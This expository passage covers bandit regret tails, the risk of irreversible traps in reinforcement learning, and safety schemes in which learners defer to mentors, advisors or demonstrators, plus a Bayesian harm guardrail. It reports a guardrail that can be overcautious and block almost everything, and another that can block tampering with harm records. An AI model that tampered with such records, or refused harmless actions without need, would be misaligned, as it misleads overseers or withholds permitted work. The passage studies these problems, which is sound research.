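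This tail is lighter than 1/x because rewards of 0 or 1 do not meet the condition. A 0 is the worst possible result, and its probability always differs clearly between the two averages. The condition usually fails when the lowest possible reward has a positive probability, and it holds for most continuous families. The tail gets closer to 1/x as the arms become more closely matched, and with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.5, its exponent is −1.03.

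Panda and Agrawal (2026), in *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, generalize KL-UCB to much broader families of reward distributions, so the learner can assume less about their shape. They prove that the algorithm's tail is never heavier than roughly 1/x. They also show that Fan and Glynn's condition fails for two widely studied families, which are all rewards between two fixed limits and all rewards with a known bound on a moment such as the average square. For these families, 1/x is only an upper limit, and the exact tail is still unknown. If the rewards can take only a known, finite set of values, Panda and Agrawal find the exact exponent, which matches Fan and Glynn's lower bound.

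### Squared losses and wrong variances

Someone who dislikes large losses might want to minimize the mean squared regret, which is 90 times as high for the erratic learner as for the other learner at the start. With a 1/x tail, low expected regret does not keep mean squared regret low. Regret near T occurs with probability about 1/T, so it adds about T² × 1/T = T to the mean squared regret. Fan and Glynn prove that, under their condition, the average of regret raised to the power 1 + δ grows at least roughly as T^δ, for any positive δ. Mean squared regret therefore grows almost in proportion to T or faster, while expected regret grows only as ln T.

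The 1/x tail also leaves no margin for error in the model. Suppose KL-UCB assumes normal rewards with variance σ², but their variance is actually σ₀². The tail then becomes roughly

P(regret > x) ≈ x^(−σ²/σ₀²).

If the true variance is larger than assumed, the exponent rises above −1, and expected regret grows at least about as fast as T^(1 − σ²/σ₀²). This rate is √T when the true variance is twice the assumed value. When the true variance is only 10 percent larger, the rate is T^0.09, which overtakes ln T only when T has 18 digits. The learner loses consistency in both cases, but a small error in the variance may not matter much at realistic horizons.

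Dependence between successive rewards has a similar effect, even when each reward on its own has the distribution the learner is designed for. In one of Fan and Glynn's examples, the best arm gives a reward of 1 on 80 percent of tries and the second-best on 70 percent. With independent rewards, the tail exponent for KL-UCB is −1.34. If the best arm instead succeeds 87.5 percent of the time after a success and 50 percent after a failure, it still succeeds on 80 percent of tries overall. But its failures now come in clusters, which makes a bad start much more likely, and the exponent rises to −0.58.

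### Exploring more than the minimum

Fan and Glynn's remedy is to explore more. If KL-UCB uses (1 + b) ln t in its index instead of ln t, the tail becomes about x^(−(1+b)) or lighter, and expected regret is 1 + b times as large. With b = 1, the chance of a one-in-a-million loss falls to about one in a trillion, and the average loss doubles. The extra exploration also protects against underestimating the variance. For normal rewards, expected regret stays logarithmic as long as the true variance is at most 1 + b times the assumed one.

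UCB1 already has such a margin. For the arms with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5, it eventually tries the worse arm about four times as often as the Lai–Robbins minimum. Fan and Glynn's formula gives UCB1 a tail of about x^(−6.9) in this case.

No learner can avoid this trade-off. Suppose that, on every problem in a family, a learner has at most about an exp(−f(T)) chance of giving a worse arm more than an equal share of the rounds, where f grows at least as fast as ln T but more slowly than T. Fan and Glynn prove that the learner must then try that arm at least about f(T)/KL(worse, better) times on average. Setting f(T) = ln T gives the Lai–Robbins bound again.

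A learner could therefore make disasters exponentially rare only by giving up logarithmic regret. *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-tailed Risk* (Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu, 2022) proves that a consistent learner's chance of linear regret (regret proportional to T) cannot fall as fast as exp(−T^β), for any positive β. But a learner that gives up consistency can achieve such a rate and still keep its expected regret on the hardest problem for each T close to the best possible, which is about √T.

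Their learner resembles UCB1 but adds a different term to each arm's average. After n tries of an arm, the usual term is proportional to √(ln T / n), and the new term is proportional to √(T ln T) / n. In a run of a million rounds, the new term is 100 times as large as the usual one after 100 tries and 10 times as large after 10,000. For roughly the first √T rounds, the learner keeps trying both arms regardless of the results. After that, the term shrinks faster than usual, so the learner exploits more toward the end.

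The proof is simplest for a version that permanently drops an arm once another looks clearly better. For this version to wrongly drop the best arm after n tries, the averages must be off by enough to overcome the added terms, and also by at least the true gap Δ. The chance of the first error is about exp(−cT ln T / n), for some constant c, which is tiny when n is small. The chance of the second is about exp(−cnΔ²), which is tiny when n is large. A wrong drop requires both errors, so its chance is at most the smaller of the two, which is no larger than about exp(−cΔ√(T ln T)) for any n. With the usual term, the chance of the first error is only a power of 1/T, so a mistake after a few tries is much more likely.

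The design has a worst-case expected regret of at most order √(T ln T), and its chance of linear regret falls as exp(−c√T). A wrong guess about the variance changes only the constants. A standard bandit learner can keep its regret on K arms below the order of √(KT ln(T/δ)) with probability 1 − δ, but its designer must choose δ beforehand and build it in. A refined version of the new design meets a bound of order √(KT) × ln(T/δ)/√(ln T) for every δ at once.

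*Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits* (Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu, 2023) covers the intermediate cases, in which a learner's expected regret over T rounds of any fixed problem grows at most as T^β, apart from logarithmic factors. If T is known in advance, such a learner can reduce the chance of a regret above x to about exp(−T^β). If T is unknown, the best it can do is about exp(−x^β). For β = ½, a million rounds and a regret of 10,000, these chances are about exp(−1,000) and exp(−100), ignoring constants and logarithms. When T is known, the learner can do more of its exploring at the start, before an unlucky streak has added much regret.

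### Forced exploration

All these designs assume that the learner knows something about the scale of the rewards. *Reliable Scale-Free Bandits via Empirical Likelihood* (Gupta, Sethi and Agrawal, 2026) describes a learner that does not need this knowledge. It follows a schedule g(t) that grows faster than ln t, such as (ln t)². If it has tried any arms fewer than g(t) times, it tries one of them. Otherwise it picks the arm with the highest index, which is the arm's observed average plus, optionally, a small bonus that depends on how much its rewards have varied.

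Gupta and colleagues give an example in which an index of this kind fails without forced exploration. One arm always pays 1. The other pays 200 with 1 percent probability and 0 otherwise, so its average is 2. In 99 percent of runs, the second arm's first reward is 0. Its index is then 0, because the index is computed using only values between the lowest and highest rewards seen so far, and the learner never tries the arm again.

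With forced exploration, the schedule determines both the expected regret and the size of the tail. For rewards whose extreme values are exponentially rare, expected regret is at most g(T) times the sum of the gaps, plus a constant. The chance of exceeding the forced part by a large amount x falls at least as fast as exp(−C g(x)), apart from smaller factors, where C depends on the problem. For two normal arms with a common variance σ² and a slowly growing schedule, Gupta and colleagues find the exact rate for linear regret:

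ln P(regret > cT) / g(T) → −Δ²/(2σ²),

for any c between 0 and Δ. This is about the chance that the best arm looks worse than it is by Δ over g(T) tries. With a million rounds, g(t) = (ln t)² and Δ = σ/2, the learner makes 191 forced tries of each arm, and the formula gives a chance of about 4 in 100 billion. No learner with the same limit on expected tries of the worse arm, across all such problems, can achieve a better exponent.

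The table compares the designs, leaving out constants that depend on the problem.

| Learner | Expected regret on a fixed problem grows as | Value for a million rounds | Chance of linear regret falls as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized, normal rewards | ln T | 14 | 1/T |
| The same with twice the exploration | 2 ln T | 28 | 1/T² |
| Forced exploration with g(t) = (ln t)² | (ln T)² | 191 | exp(−c(ln T)²) |
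| Simchi-Levi and colleagues' 2022 design | √(T ln T) | 3,700 | exp(−c√T) |

Rare, very large losses also appear in experiments. Gupta and colleagues ran several learners on six problems, with 1,024 runs of 10,000 rounds each. R-UCB, a method that adds a confidence term but has no forced exploration, had the lowest median regret on four of the six problems. But a few very bad runs made its mean regret much higher than that of the best methods. Someone who tested it only a few times would probably have rated it too highly.

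### When several arms are equally good

Exploration can't always make the high-probability result as good as the average one. *Bandits with Multiple Optimal Arms* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) studies problems in which several arms tie for best, as when a programming task has many correct solutions. Suppose 99 of 100 arms are equally good and one is worse. A learner that knows this can pick two arms at random, ignore the rest, and run a standard bandit method on those two. In 98 percent of runs, both are best arms and the learner's regret is zero. In the other 2 percent, its regret over T rounds can be on the order of √T, or about 1,000 for a million rounds, which makes the average over all runs about 20.

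This average is close to the best possible, but no learner can guarantee a regret of about 20 with high probability. Ji and colleagues prove that any learner with such a low worst-case expected regret must have, with a probability that does not shrink to zero, a regret of order √T, apart from logarithmic factors. The average is low because most runs have no regret and only a few have a very large one.

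### When expected regret is the right aim

Each disaster adds its size times its probability to expected regret. As Panda and Agrawal note, minimizing expected regret is the same as maximizing expected total reward, so it is the right aim for anyone who values rewards in proportion to their amount.

A good average most plausibly protects someone who faces many separate problems. A company that ran 10,000 independent experiments with either of the learners described at the beginning would lose about 10 million rewards in total. With the erratic learner, that total would typically vary by about 9 percent, which the company could probably tolerate. Averaging works only if the runs have independent outcomes. If every experiment relies on the same wrong variance, repeating them does not cancel the error.

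Making very large losses less likely may also lose more reward than it saves. For the arms with reward probabilities 0.6 and 0.5, an unlucky streak that keeps KL-UCB from the better arm for a million rounds loses 100,000 rewards. The chance of such a streak is only 1 in 91 million, so it adds about a thousandth of a reward to the expected loss, but even doubling the exploration would lose tens of rewards in every run.

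A lighter tail matters more when a person plays only once or when large losses do disproportionate harm. Simchi-Levi and colleagues compare a learner designed only for expected regret to an investment portfolio chosen only for its expected return. A fund that goes bankrupt after losing 100,000 is much worse off than 100 funds that each lose 1,000. Similarly, a clinical trial that settles on the worse treatment harms its own patients even if other trials go well.

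## What can be promised when one mistake is irreversible?

UCB1 keeps its regret low by trying every arm and returning to those that have done badly. This works because a bad try loses at most one round's reward, and the learner can then go on as before. The same policy can ruin the learner if a single try can end all future reward.

Suppose a learner must choose between two unmarked doors. One leads to a room where it earns 1 every round, the other to a room where it earns 0 every round, and neither room has an exit. The second room is a trap, meaning a state from which the learner cannot recover. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a trap more formally as a state that, once entered, forces regret to grow at least in proportion to the number of rounds.

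The good door is on the left in one possible world and on the right in another. If the learner opens the left door with probability p, it ends up in the trap with probability 1 − p in the first world and p in the second. These probabilities add up to 1, so in at least one of the worlds the learner is trapped with probability at least 1/2, and its expected regret over T rounds is at least T/2.

With the 0.4 and 0.6 coins, a learner could reduce δ by tossing more often. More observations do not help here, because everything the learner can observe before it opens a door is equally likely in both worlds. It gets its first evidence about which world it is in by opening a door, which it cannot undo.

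Regret compares the learner with someone who knows which door is good. If a coin toss decided what was behind the doors only after the learner had chosen, nobody could do better than chance, so the learner would have no regret on average, even though it might end up in the bad room. The learner's difficulty is that it lacks knowledge someone else could have.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem and classifies the assumptions researchers use to avoid it. The most common is that every mistake is recoverable, either because someone regularly returns the learner to its starting point or because the learner can get from any state to any other. A less obvious version measures regret only from the learner's current position, so a learner in the bad room has zero regret because nothing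 it does there makes any difference. The alternatives are to give the learner enough knowledge in advance or to let it ask for help.

### Why eventual optimality can be fatal

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study asymptotic optimality, an ambitious goal that uses this lenient standard. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate, its expected future reward almost surely approaches the best possible from its present position. An agent that has fallen into a trap can still be asymptotically optimal. The paper proves that requiring asymptotic optimality also leads agents into traps.

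The theorem assumes that the true environment offers no way to secure almost maximal reward forever. Under this "No Heaven" assumption, any given event will almost surely either happen or become inaccessible to an asymptotically optimal agent. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is either destroyed or left unable to cause its own destruction. Cohen and colleagues call an agent in the second state "incapacitated", because a person or an autopilot incapable of self-destruction would have lost many ordinary abilities.

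The proof shows that the agent has to try everything:

1. Suppose that the agent often has the opportunity to jump off a high ledge, but does so only n times in its whole life.
2. Imagine a second environment that is identical to the real one until jump number n + 1, after which every reward is maximal forever.
3. The agent never makes that jump, so it sees and does the same things in both environments. In the imagined one, it passes up a heaven that is one jump away, again and again, so it is not asymptotically optimal there.
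4. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore jump infinitely often, and the same is true of anything else that it keeps having the opportunity to do.
5. If each jump destroys the agent with probability at least ε, its chance of surviving n jumps is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero. With ε at one in a thousand, this chance is below 1 percent after about 4,600 jumps.

One of the paper's authors wondered as a child whether a person who jumped from high enough would be able to fly, and was bothered by the thought of constantly missing a huge opportunity. The child never tested the idea, but an asymptotically optimal agent must eventually test ideas like this one.

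A Bayesian agent that maximizes expected reward can stop exploring before it learns which action is best. In an example from the paper, one action always pays ½. The other either pays 0 until some unknown round and 1 from then on, or pays 0 forever. The agent initially assigns a 50 percent probability to the action paying 0 forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action in the first round is better than never trying it. But if the agent tries it in round 100 and gets 0, the probability that it will never pay rises to 99 percent. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, compared with 0.5 for the safe action, so the agent stops exploring. It may miss a great reward, but it also stops taking risks to gain information.

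### Mentee

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. Mentee has Bayesian beliefs about the environment and the mentor's behavior. The more information it expects to gain from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over control. Otherwise, it maximizes expected reward.

The paper proves that, with probability 1, Mentee's probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero, and its expected reward in the long run is at least what the mentor would get from the same position. The first result holds because Mentee's prior contains only a finite amount of uncertainty. If the probability of deferring kept returning to some fixed level above zero, Mentee would gain an infinite amount of information, which is impossible.

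Only Mentee's exploration is safe, and only if the mentor is safe. When Mentee acts on its own beliefs, it may generalize badly and enter a trap. The comparison with the mentor would not reveal this, because a mentor who took over inside the trap would do just as badly.

In a simulated test, agents moved around a grid of 100 cells, where each cell had a 20 percent chance of containing a trap that took away 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7 percent of steps.

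### Delegating to an advisor

Kosoy proves a bound that includes the full loss from falling into a trap. In each round, the learner either chooses an action itself or delegates the choice to an advisor. In the discussion of *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, Michael Cohen's post about cosmic rays, Kosoy describes the assumptions that the advisor never enters a trap and always has at least a small probability of taking the best action. The advisor may otherwise be mediocre.

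The learner also needs a finite list of N hypotheses, one of which is true. Each describes how the environment works and how the advisor behaves in it. The learner then proceeds as follows:

1. It gives every hypothesis a prior of 1/N.
2. At regular intervals, it draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and plans to do what would be best if that hypothesis were true.
3. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action according to *every* hypothesis still on the list. If so, it acts. Otherwise it delegates.
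4. It updates its beliefs after every round and discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η.

In the two-door example, the left door is good and the advisor would open it under one hypothesis, and the same is true of the right door under the other. Neither door passes the check, so the learner delegates, and the advisor opens the good one.

In longer problems, each delegation tests the learner's current hypothesis. Suppose that under this hypothesis the advisor takes the planned action at least 10 percent of the time. If the advisor takes it, the learner can discard every hypothesis under which the advisor would never do so. If the advisor does not take it in 44 delegations, that outcome had a probability of less than 1 percent under the current hypothesis.

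As long as the true hypothesis is on the list, the learner cannot enter a trap, because the advisor never would under that hypothesis. But an unlucky run of observations can make the learner discard the true hypothesis. The chance of this is at most ηN, by the bound η/π on how far a true hypothesis can fall, and a term of this size appears in Kosoy's regret bound. Lowering η can make the failure probability arbitrarily small, but false hypotheses then stay on the list longer, so the learner has to delegate more often.

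The right threshold depends on how far ahead the learner plans. With discount factor γ, its horizon is roughly H = 1/(1 − γ) rounds. A trap can forfeit the reward of the whole horizon, while the loss from an ordinary mistake does not keep growing with H. Kosoy therefore lowers the threshold η in proportion to H^(−1/4), and explains in the discussion that "the more long-term the plan is, the more cautious the AI becomes". Total regret is then at most proportional to H^(3/4), and the number of delegations is, with high probability, at most proportional to H^(1/4). If the horizon becomes 10,000 times as long, the threshold and the limit on regret per round each fall to a tenth, and the limit on delegations rises tenfold.

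Cohen asked in the discussion whether the learner takes an action in some state only after seeing the human do so. Kosoy answered that it generalizes from what it has observed, so the exact state does not have to recur. The bound depends instead on the number of hypotheses, and a thousand times as many hypotheses raise it more than 30,000 times. The learner must also fix its horizon in advance. The advisor is assumed to have good judgment and to avoid states in which someone has tampered with its advice or with the rewards. Kosoy mentions an extension that allows the advisor a small probability of such failures.

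### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

A finite list of hypotheses and states is a serious restriction, because a real learner may never see exactly the same situation twice. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a learner whose payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round. Its overall chance of survival is the product of these payoffs, so small risks accumulate. A learner that is 99.9 percent safe in each round has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 rounds.

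The paper proves that, in general, any learner must either keep asking its mentor for help or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But the learner can do better if how the mentor acts belongs to a class of rules that the learner could learn if mistakes were harmless. It can then avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor, while the share of rounds in which it asks for help goes to zero.

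Plaut and colleagues extend this result to learners that also aim for high reward. They assume that the learner can measure how similar two situations are, and that what it learns in one applies to similar ones. The learner asks for help when its situation is unlike any it knows. They compare its reward with that of a mentor who starts from the same point, so all the reward it loses by falling into a trap counts against it.

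Regret per round goes to zero, but slowly when situations differ in many ways. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, total regret over T rounds grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants, regret per round after a million rounds is about 3 percent of its initial value for n = 1, but about 53 percent for n = 10.

### Imitating a demonstrator

A learner does not need a list of traps, or even a definition of reward, if it can behave enough like someone who avoids danger. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe an imitator that learns from a human demonstrator while both are acting in an environment that never restarts. It has a list of models of the demonstrator's behavior, one of which must be correct, and updates their probabilities whenever the demonstrator acts. At each step it does the following:

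1. It ranks the models from most to least probable. It keeps every model that has at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the models above it, where α is a small number.
2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of these models gives to the demonstrator taking it.
3. It takes each action with that lowest probability.
4. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, θ, it asks the demonstrator to act.

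Suppose two models remain. Under one, the demonstrator goes left 70 percent of the time and right 30 percent, and under the other it goes each way 50 percent of the time. The imitator goes left with probability 50 percent, right with probability 30 percent, and asks with probability 20 percent.

If the true model is among those the imitator keeps, the imitator is never more likely to take an action on its own than the demonstrator would be. The demonstrator may also take that action when asked, so the action's total probability is at most 1 + θ times what it would be if the demonstrator acted alone, where θ is the probability that the imitator asks. These factors multiply over time. If the imitator asks with a probability of 10 percent in each of ten steps and never asks again, no event becomes more than about 2.6 times as likely as under the demonstrator.

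With probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is the true model's prior, the true model always stays on the list. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the expected sum of θ³ over all time is finite, so the imitator asks less and less. But the sum of θ can be infinite, so no constant factor bounds how much more likely an event can become over unlimited time.

The main theorem therefore sets a limit for each number of steps. If a bad event's probability under the demonstrator is small enough, its probability under the imitator is small too, but the imitator's probability may shrink only with the cube of a logarithm. Suppose there are two possible actions and 100 steps, the true model has a prior of 50 percent, and α/w is 1 percent. The theorem then guarantees that the event's probability under the imitator is below 1 percent only if its probability under the demonstrator is below about 10⁻⁴³⁰⁰⁰.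 With the simple argument above, about 10⁻³² is low enough, because θ is at most 1 and so each step at most doubles the event's probability. The theorem gives the stronger limit only over billions of steps or more.

The method looks far better in the paper's small simulation. The demonstrator is a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three clients, each of whom leaves if the choices clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator starts with about half a million models of the agent. In 20 runs of about 10,750 requests each, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client left.

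Imitation has an advantage when nobody can say how bad the worst outcome would be. Most theorems about imitation assume a limit on the loss from any event. Cohen and colleagues do not assume one, and they point out that a demonstrator who never does something may have an arbitrarily good reason. Their bound requires the environment to respond to an action in the same way whoever takes it. It also requires α to be well below the prior of the true model, and the designer has to estimate that prior.

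### Abstaining

Advisors and demonstrators may not always be available. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, replace them with an option to do nothing. In each round, the learner sees a situation and either abstains, which always earns 0, or commits to an existing way of acting. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The learner knows one situation in which committing is worthwhile. It also knows that the reward for committing changes by at most L for each unit of distance between situations.

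The first of Liaw and Plaut's two impossibility results concerns learners that always commit in the first round, as UCB1 does when it tries every arm once. Suppose the reward for committing is 1 − Ld, where d is the distance from the familiar situation. Under some distributions of situations, d has an infinite average even though every value of d is finite. The expected loss from that one commitment is then also infinite.

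The second result shows that caution cannot always help. Suppose there are T rounds, and every situation is at distance T from the familiar one. Committing might earn 1 everywhere, or it might earn 1 − LT at that distance, and a learner can't find out which by abstaining. As with the two doors, no learner does well in both cases. With L = 1 and 1,000 rounds, a learner that commits even once loses 999 in the bad case, while one that never commits misses out on 1,000 in the good case.

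Between these extremes, a cautious learner can succeed. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm always abstains when a situation is farther than about ln T from the familiar one. It divides the region inside that distance into small cells and commits in each cell until the results show that committing there is harmful. When T is a million rounds, ln T is about 14, so the loss from a single mistake is at most about 14L, which the learner can tolerate.

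If situations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, regret per round goes to zero. When a single number describes a situation, the regret bound is proportional to

T^(2/3) × (ln T)² + T × Pr[distance ≥ ln T].

The second term is the reward the learner may miss by abstaining in unfamiliar situations. Ignoring constants, the first term is larger than T until about round 25 million. Until then, the bound is no better than the one for always abstaining, which loses at most 1 per round.

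Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no loss in their model is strictly irreversible, because any finite loss becomes small relative to a long enough run. The loss from a trap grows with the length of the run. The method also requires a safe way to do nothing, which a surgeon halfway through an operation may not have.

### A Bayesian limit on the risk of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers a guardrail that checks each action before an AI system takes it. It compares the problem to consulting a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory of the world, though nobody knows which. A majority vote may overrule that person. A committee that follows whichever member predicts the highest probability of harm never underestimates the danger, but it may approve almost nothing. As a compromise, the paper proposes considering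 only the theories that remain reasonably plausible given the data.

The guardrail has a list of theories, which may be infinite, and each gives a probability of harm for every action. It ranks them by posterior probability and keeps those that pass the same test with α as the imitator's models. Let π be the prior of the true theory. If α is less than δπ, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

true probability of harm ≤ the highest probability of harm under any theory it keeps,

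for every action and at every time. The proof takes two steps. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δπ, which is the bound η/π again. A posterior above α is always enough to keep a theory on the list, because the combined probability of all the theories is only 1.

The observations do not need to be independent, which matters because an agent's actions affect what it sees next. For independent observations, the paper gives a tighter bound that uses only the theory with the highest product of posterior and predicted harm. But that bound holds only after an unknown number of observations, so it gives no guarantee at the start.

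The bound limits the probability of harm from each action, but harm can still occur. If a guardrail allows every action whose bound is at most 10 percent, an agent that takes 25 such actions could have about a 93 percent chance of causing harm. Keeping the total risk over a thousand actions at 1 percent, not counting δ, requires a limit of about one in 100,000 per action.

α mainly determines how cautious the guardrail is. If the true theory has a prior of one in a million and δ is 1 percent, α must be less than one in 100 million. Any theory with a posterior above that level can then by itself block an action, even if the action is harmless under every other theory.

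Bengio and colleagues tested this with a bandit problem in which an arm "explodes" and ends the run if its reward is too high, to represent a conflict between profit and safety. There were 1,024 equally likely theories about the rewards, and each run lasted at most 25 rounds. With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. Explosions were common when α was close to 1, because the guardrail rarely rejected anything. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that averages the theories' predictions. Guaranteeing δ = 5 percent here requires an α below one in 20,000, which is at the cautious end of the range. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems and suggest that a mentor could help by demonstrating which actions are harmless.

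The same caution can protect against tampering. Under one theory, "harm" means that harm has occurred, and under another it means that someone has recorded it. Both make the same predictions while the records are accurate, so data cannot distinguish them. If α is small enough, the guardrail is likely to keep both theories and can block even the first action that would falsify the records.

### Learning about a trap before reaching it

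Each of these methods needs a helper, a safe option or good prior knowledge. A more ambitious idea is to describe the environments in which a learner can avoid traps by itself, and to argue that our world is one of them.

A critic of this learning-theoretic approach raised the example of nuclear war. Suppose an agent considers it 5 percent likely that a nuclear war would be good, perhaps because it would prevent the use of other destructive technologies for a long time. A learner that regularly draws a hypothesis at random and acts on it would have a 5 percent chance of starting a war in each learning period. If further learning did not change that figure, the chance of war would exceed one half after 14 periods. The objection applies to learners like this one, but Kosoy's learner would delegate to its advisor instead, provided that it still had a hypothesis under which the advisor would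 never start a war.

The reply was that a good learner would already know enough to reject the idea of starting a war, and that a theory should explain how this is possible. The proposed explanation is that learning happens in layers. A simple learner explores first, in an environment where it rarely falls into traps. Its findings let a more powerful learner explore further at low risk, and so on. Evolution, human civilization and individual people could be successive layers.

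This is safe only if the total risk across all layers is small. The risk at each layer must therefore shrink quickly enough from one layer to the next, as the yearly chance of a fatal corruption must shrink from year to year in Cohen's cosmic-ray example.

The critic thought such environments worth studying but doubted that our world is one of them. Most species have gone extinct, and people avoid nuclear war by constantly thinking ahead rather than by trial and error. The critic preferred to drop the demand that a learner eventually do well in every environment, and instead have it maximize expected value under its beliefs. The defender worried that this could make a learner too timid. If it begins with a strong enough suspicion that raising its left arm will send it to hell, it will never raise that arm and so never find out that the suspicion is false.

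## How far can a stated failure probability be trusted?

The guarantees in the earlier sections describe a method before it has any data, and each holds only under the model used to prove it. Relying on a particular result therefore carries two risks that δ does not cover. The sample may be of a kind on which the method is unusually unreliable, or the model may be wrong.

### One reading, two scales

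Cox (1958), in *Some Problems Connected with Statistical Inference*, describes an experiment in which a coin toss decides whether a single measurement comes from a precise source or a crude one. Suppose a laboratory weighs an object this way and knows which scale it used. Both scales have normally distributed errors, with a standard deviation of 1 gram for the precise scale and 100 grams for the crude one.

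The obvious 95 percent interval extends 196 grams either side of a reading from the crude scale and about 2 grams either side of a reading from the precise one. But the laboratory can make its intervals 14 percent shorter on average by using 165 grams and 5 grams instead. The interval then contains the true weight 90 percent of the time with the crude scale and almost always with the precise one, which is still 95 percent overall. The example in Cox is a significance test. Under the standard theory, one chooses the test most likely to detect a real effect, and this leads to the same trade-off.

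If the laboratory chooses between the scales with a fair coin, an interval that is right 95 percent of the time overall must be right at least 90 percent of the time when the crude scale is used, because it cannot be right more than 100 percent of the time with the precise one. If the laboratory used the crude scale only one time in ten, the interval could be wrong in half of those cases and still be right 95 percent of the time overall.

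Cox accepts the shorter intervals for someone who only wants a rule with certain long-run properties, though he doubts that these are sensible properties to want. He says the intervals are "surely no good" for someone who wants to know what the data show. A laboratory that has a reading from the crude scale learns nothing about the object from knowing that the coin might have chosen the other scale. It should calculate its probabilities only over readings from the scale it used. Statisticians call this conditioning. The choice of scale is an ancillary statistic, a feature of the data that has the same distribution whatever the unknown quantity is, but may show how precise the measurement was.

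The majority rule for the 0.4 and 0.6 coins can be improved in the same way. Its failure probability of about 2 percent at 101 tosses takes no account of how large the lead is. The size of the lead, ignoring which side is ahead, has the same distribution for both coins, so it is an ancillary statistic. Among samples with a lead of k, the majority is wrong with probability

1 / (1 + 1.5ᵏ),

whichever coin it is. That is 40 percent for a result of 51 to 50 and about one in 7 million for 70 to 31. The 2 percent is an average over all the leads that might have occurred.

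### Relevant subsets

The statistician Ronald Fisher, Neyman's rival, used the term "recognizable subset" in 1956 for an identifiable group of cases in which a probability differs from its overall value. In 1959 Robert Buehler turned the idea into a betting game. *Negatively Biased Relevant Subsets Induced by the Most-Powerful One-Sided Upper Confidence Limits* (Cousins, 2011) describes the game with two players, Peter and Paula. Peter announces 95 percent intervals and offers odds of 19 to 1 that each contains the true value. Paula has the same data and no more information than Peter, and she decides whether to bet against each interval.

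Paula needs a set C of possible samples for which

Pr[ interval contains the truth, given that the sample is in C ] ≤ 0.95 − c

for some positive c, *whatever the true value is*. Buehler called such a set a relevant subset. If Paula bets only when the sample is in C, she wins money in the long run, although Peter's intervals really are right 95 percent of the time.

Cousins is interested in a case from particle physics, in which a physicist measures a quantity that cannot be negative, such as a mass, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1. The measurement plus 1.64 is a valid 95 percent upper limit. But if the true value is zero, the measurement falls below −1.64 in 5 percent of experiments, and the upper limit is then negative and obviously wrong. Paula wins every bet she makes against such limits. She also profits on average if she bets whenever the measurement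 is negative, because she wins at least 10 percent of those bets and needs only 5 percent to break even.

An interval can also be more reliable than its stated level within a relevant subset. Pawitan, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Epistemic confidence, the Dutch Book and relevant subsets*, consider an unknown whole number θ and two independent observations, each equally likely to be θ − 1, θ or θ + 1. The interval from the smaller observation to the larger one contains θ with probability 7/9, or 78 percent. If the observations differ, the interval is certain to contain θ, and observations of 3 and 5 show that θ is exactly 4. If they are equal, the interval is a single number and contains θ with probability only 1/3. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the interval contains θ. When the observations are equal, a trader can make a certain profit by buying tickets at 33 cents from people who have noticed this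 and reselling them at 78 cents to someone who still relies on the stated level.

Some relevant subsets are harder to spot. *Coverage Is Not Ordering* (2026) studies a problem in which measurements can disagree with one another to varying degrees. It finds that a set combining the samples with the most disagreement and those with the least can form a relevant subset across the whole range of possible values, although neither group does so on its own.

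### How much of the data should count?

For Neyman, the 95 percent describes the procedure, and none of these examples makes it false. Many other frequentists follow Cox and condition on ancillary statistics, but it is hard to know how much to condition on. If they condition on the entire sample, the interval is fixed, and the probability that it contains the true value is either 0 or 1, but they do not know which. Some problems have no suitable ancillary statistic. One sample can also belong to several subsets, some of which make the interval look too optimistic and others too cautious.

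Cousins knows of no general method that guarantees good results in every recognizable subset, and recommends looking for rules that perform well in practice. One such rule, which Cousins developed with Gary Feldman, is right exactly 95 percent of the time for the physicist's problem and never produces an impossible limit. It can do this because it doesn't require every interval to be a pure upper limit.

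According to Zabell (1992), Fisher believed in 1956 that the concept of recognizable subsets finally justified turning a probability about the data into one about the unknown quantity. His argument depended on an intuition that Buehler and Alan Feddersen proved false in 1963, using the familiar Student's t interval for an average. With two observations from a normal distribution, the 50 percent interval runs from one observation to the other. They found a recognizable subset in which this interval contains the true average more than 51 percent of the time, whatever the true average and variance.

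A Bayesian conditions on all the data, and the prior supplies the probability that is otherwise missing. If every interval has a posterior probability of 95 percent, and the prior's probabilities add up to one, Paula cannot find a relevant subset. Averaged over the prior, the intervals in any set C are right exactly 95 percent of the time, so they cannot be right less often than that for *every* true value.

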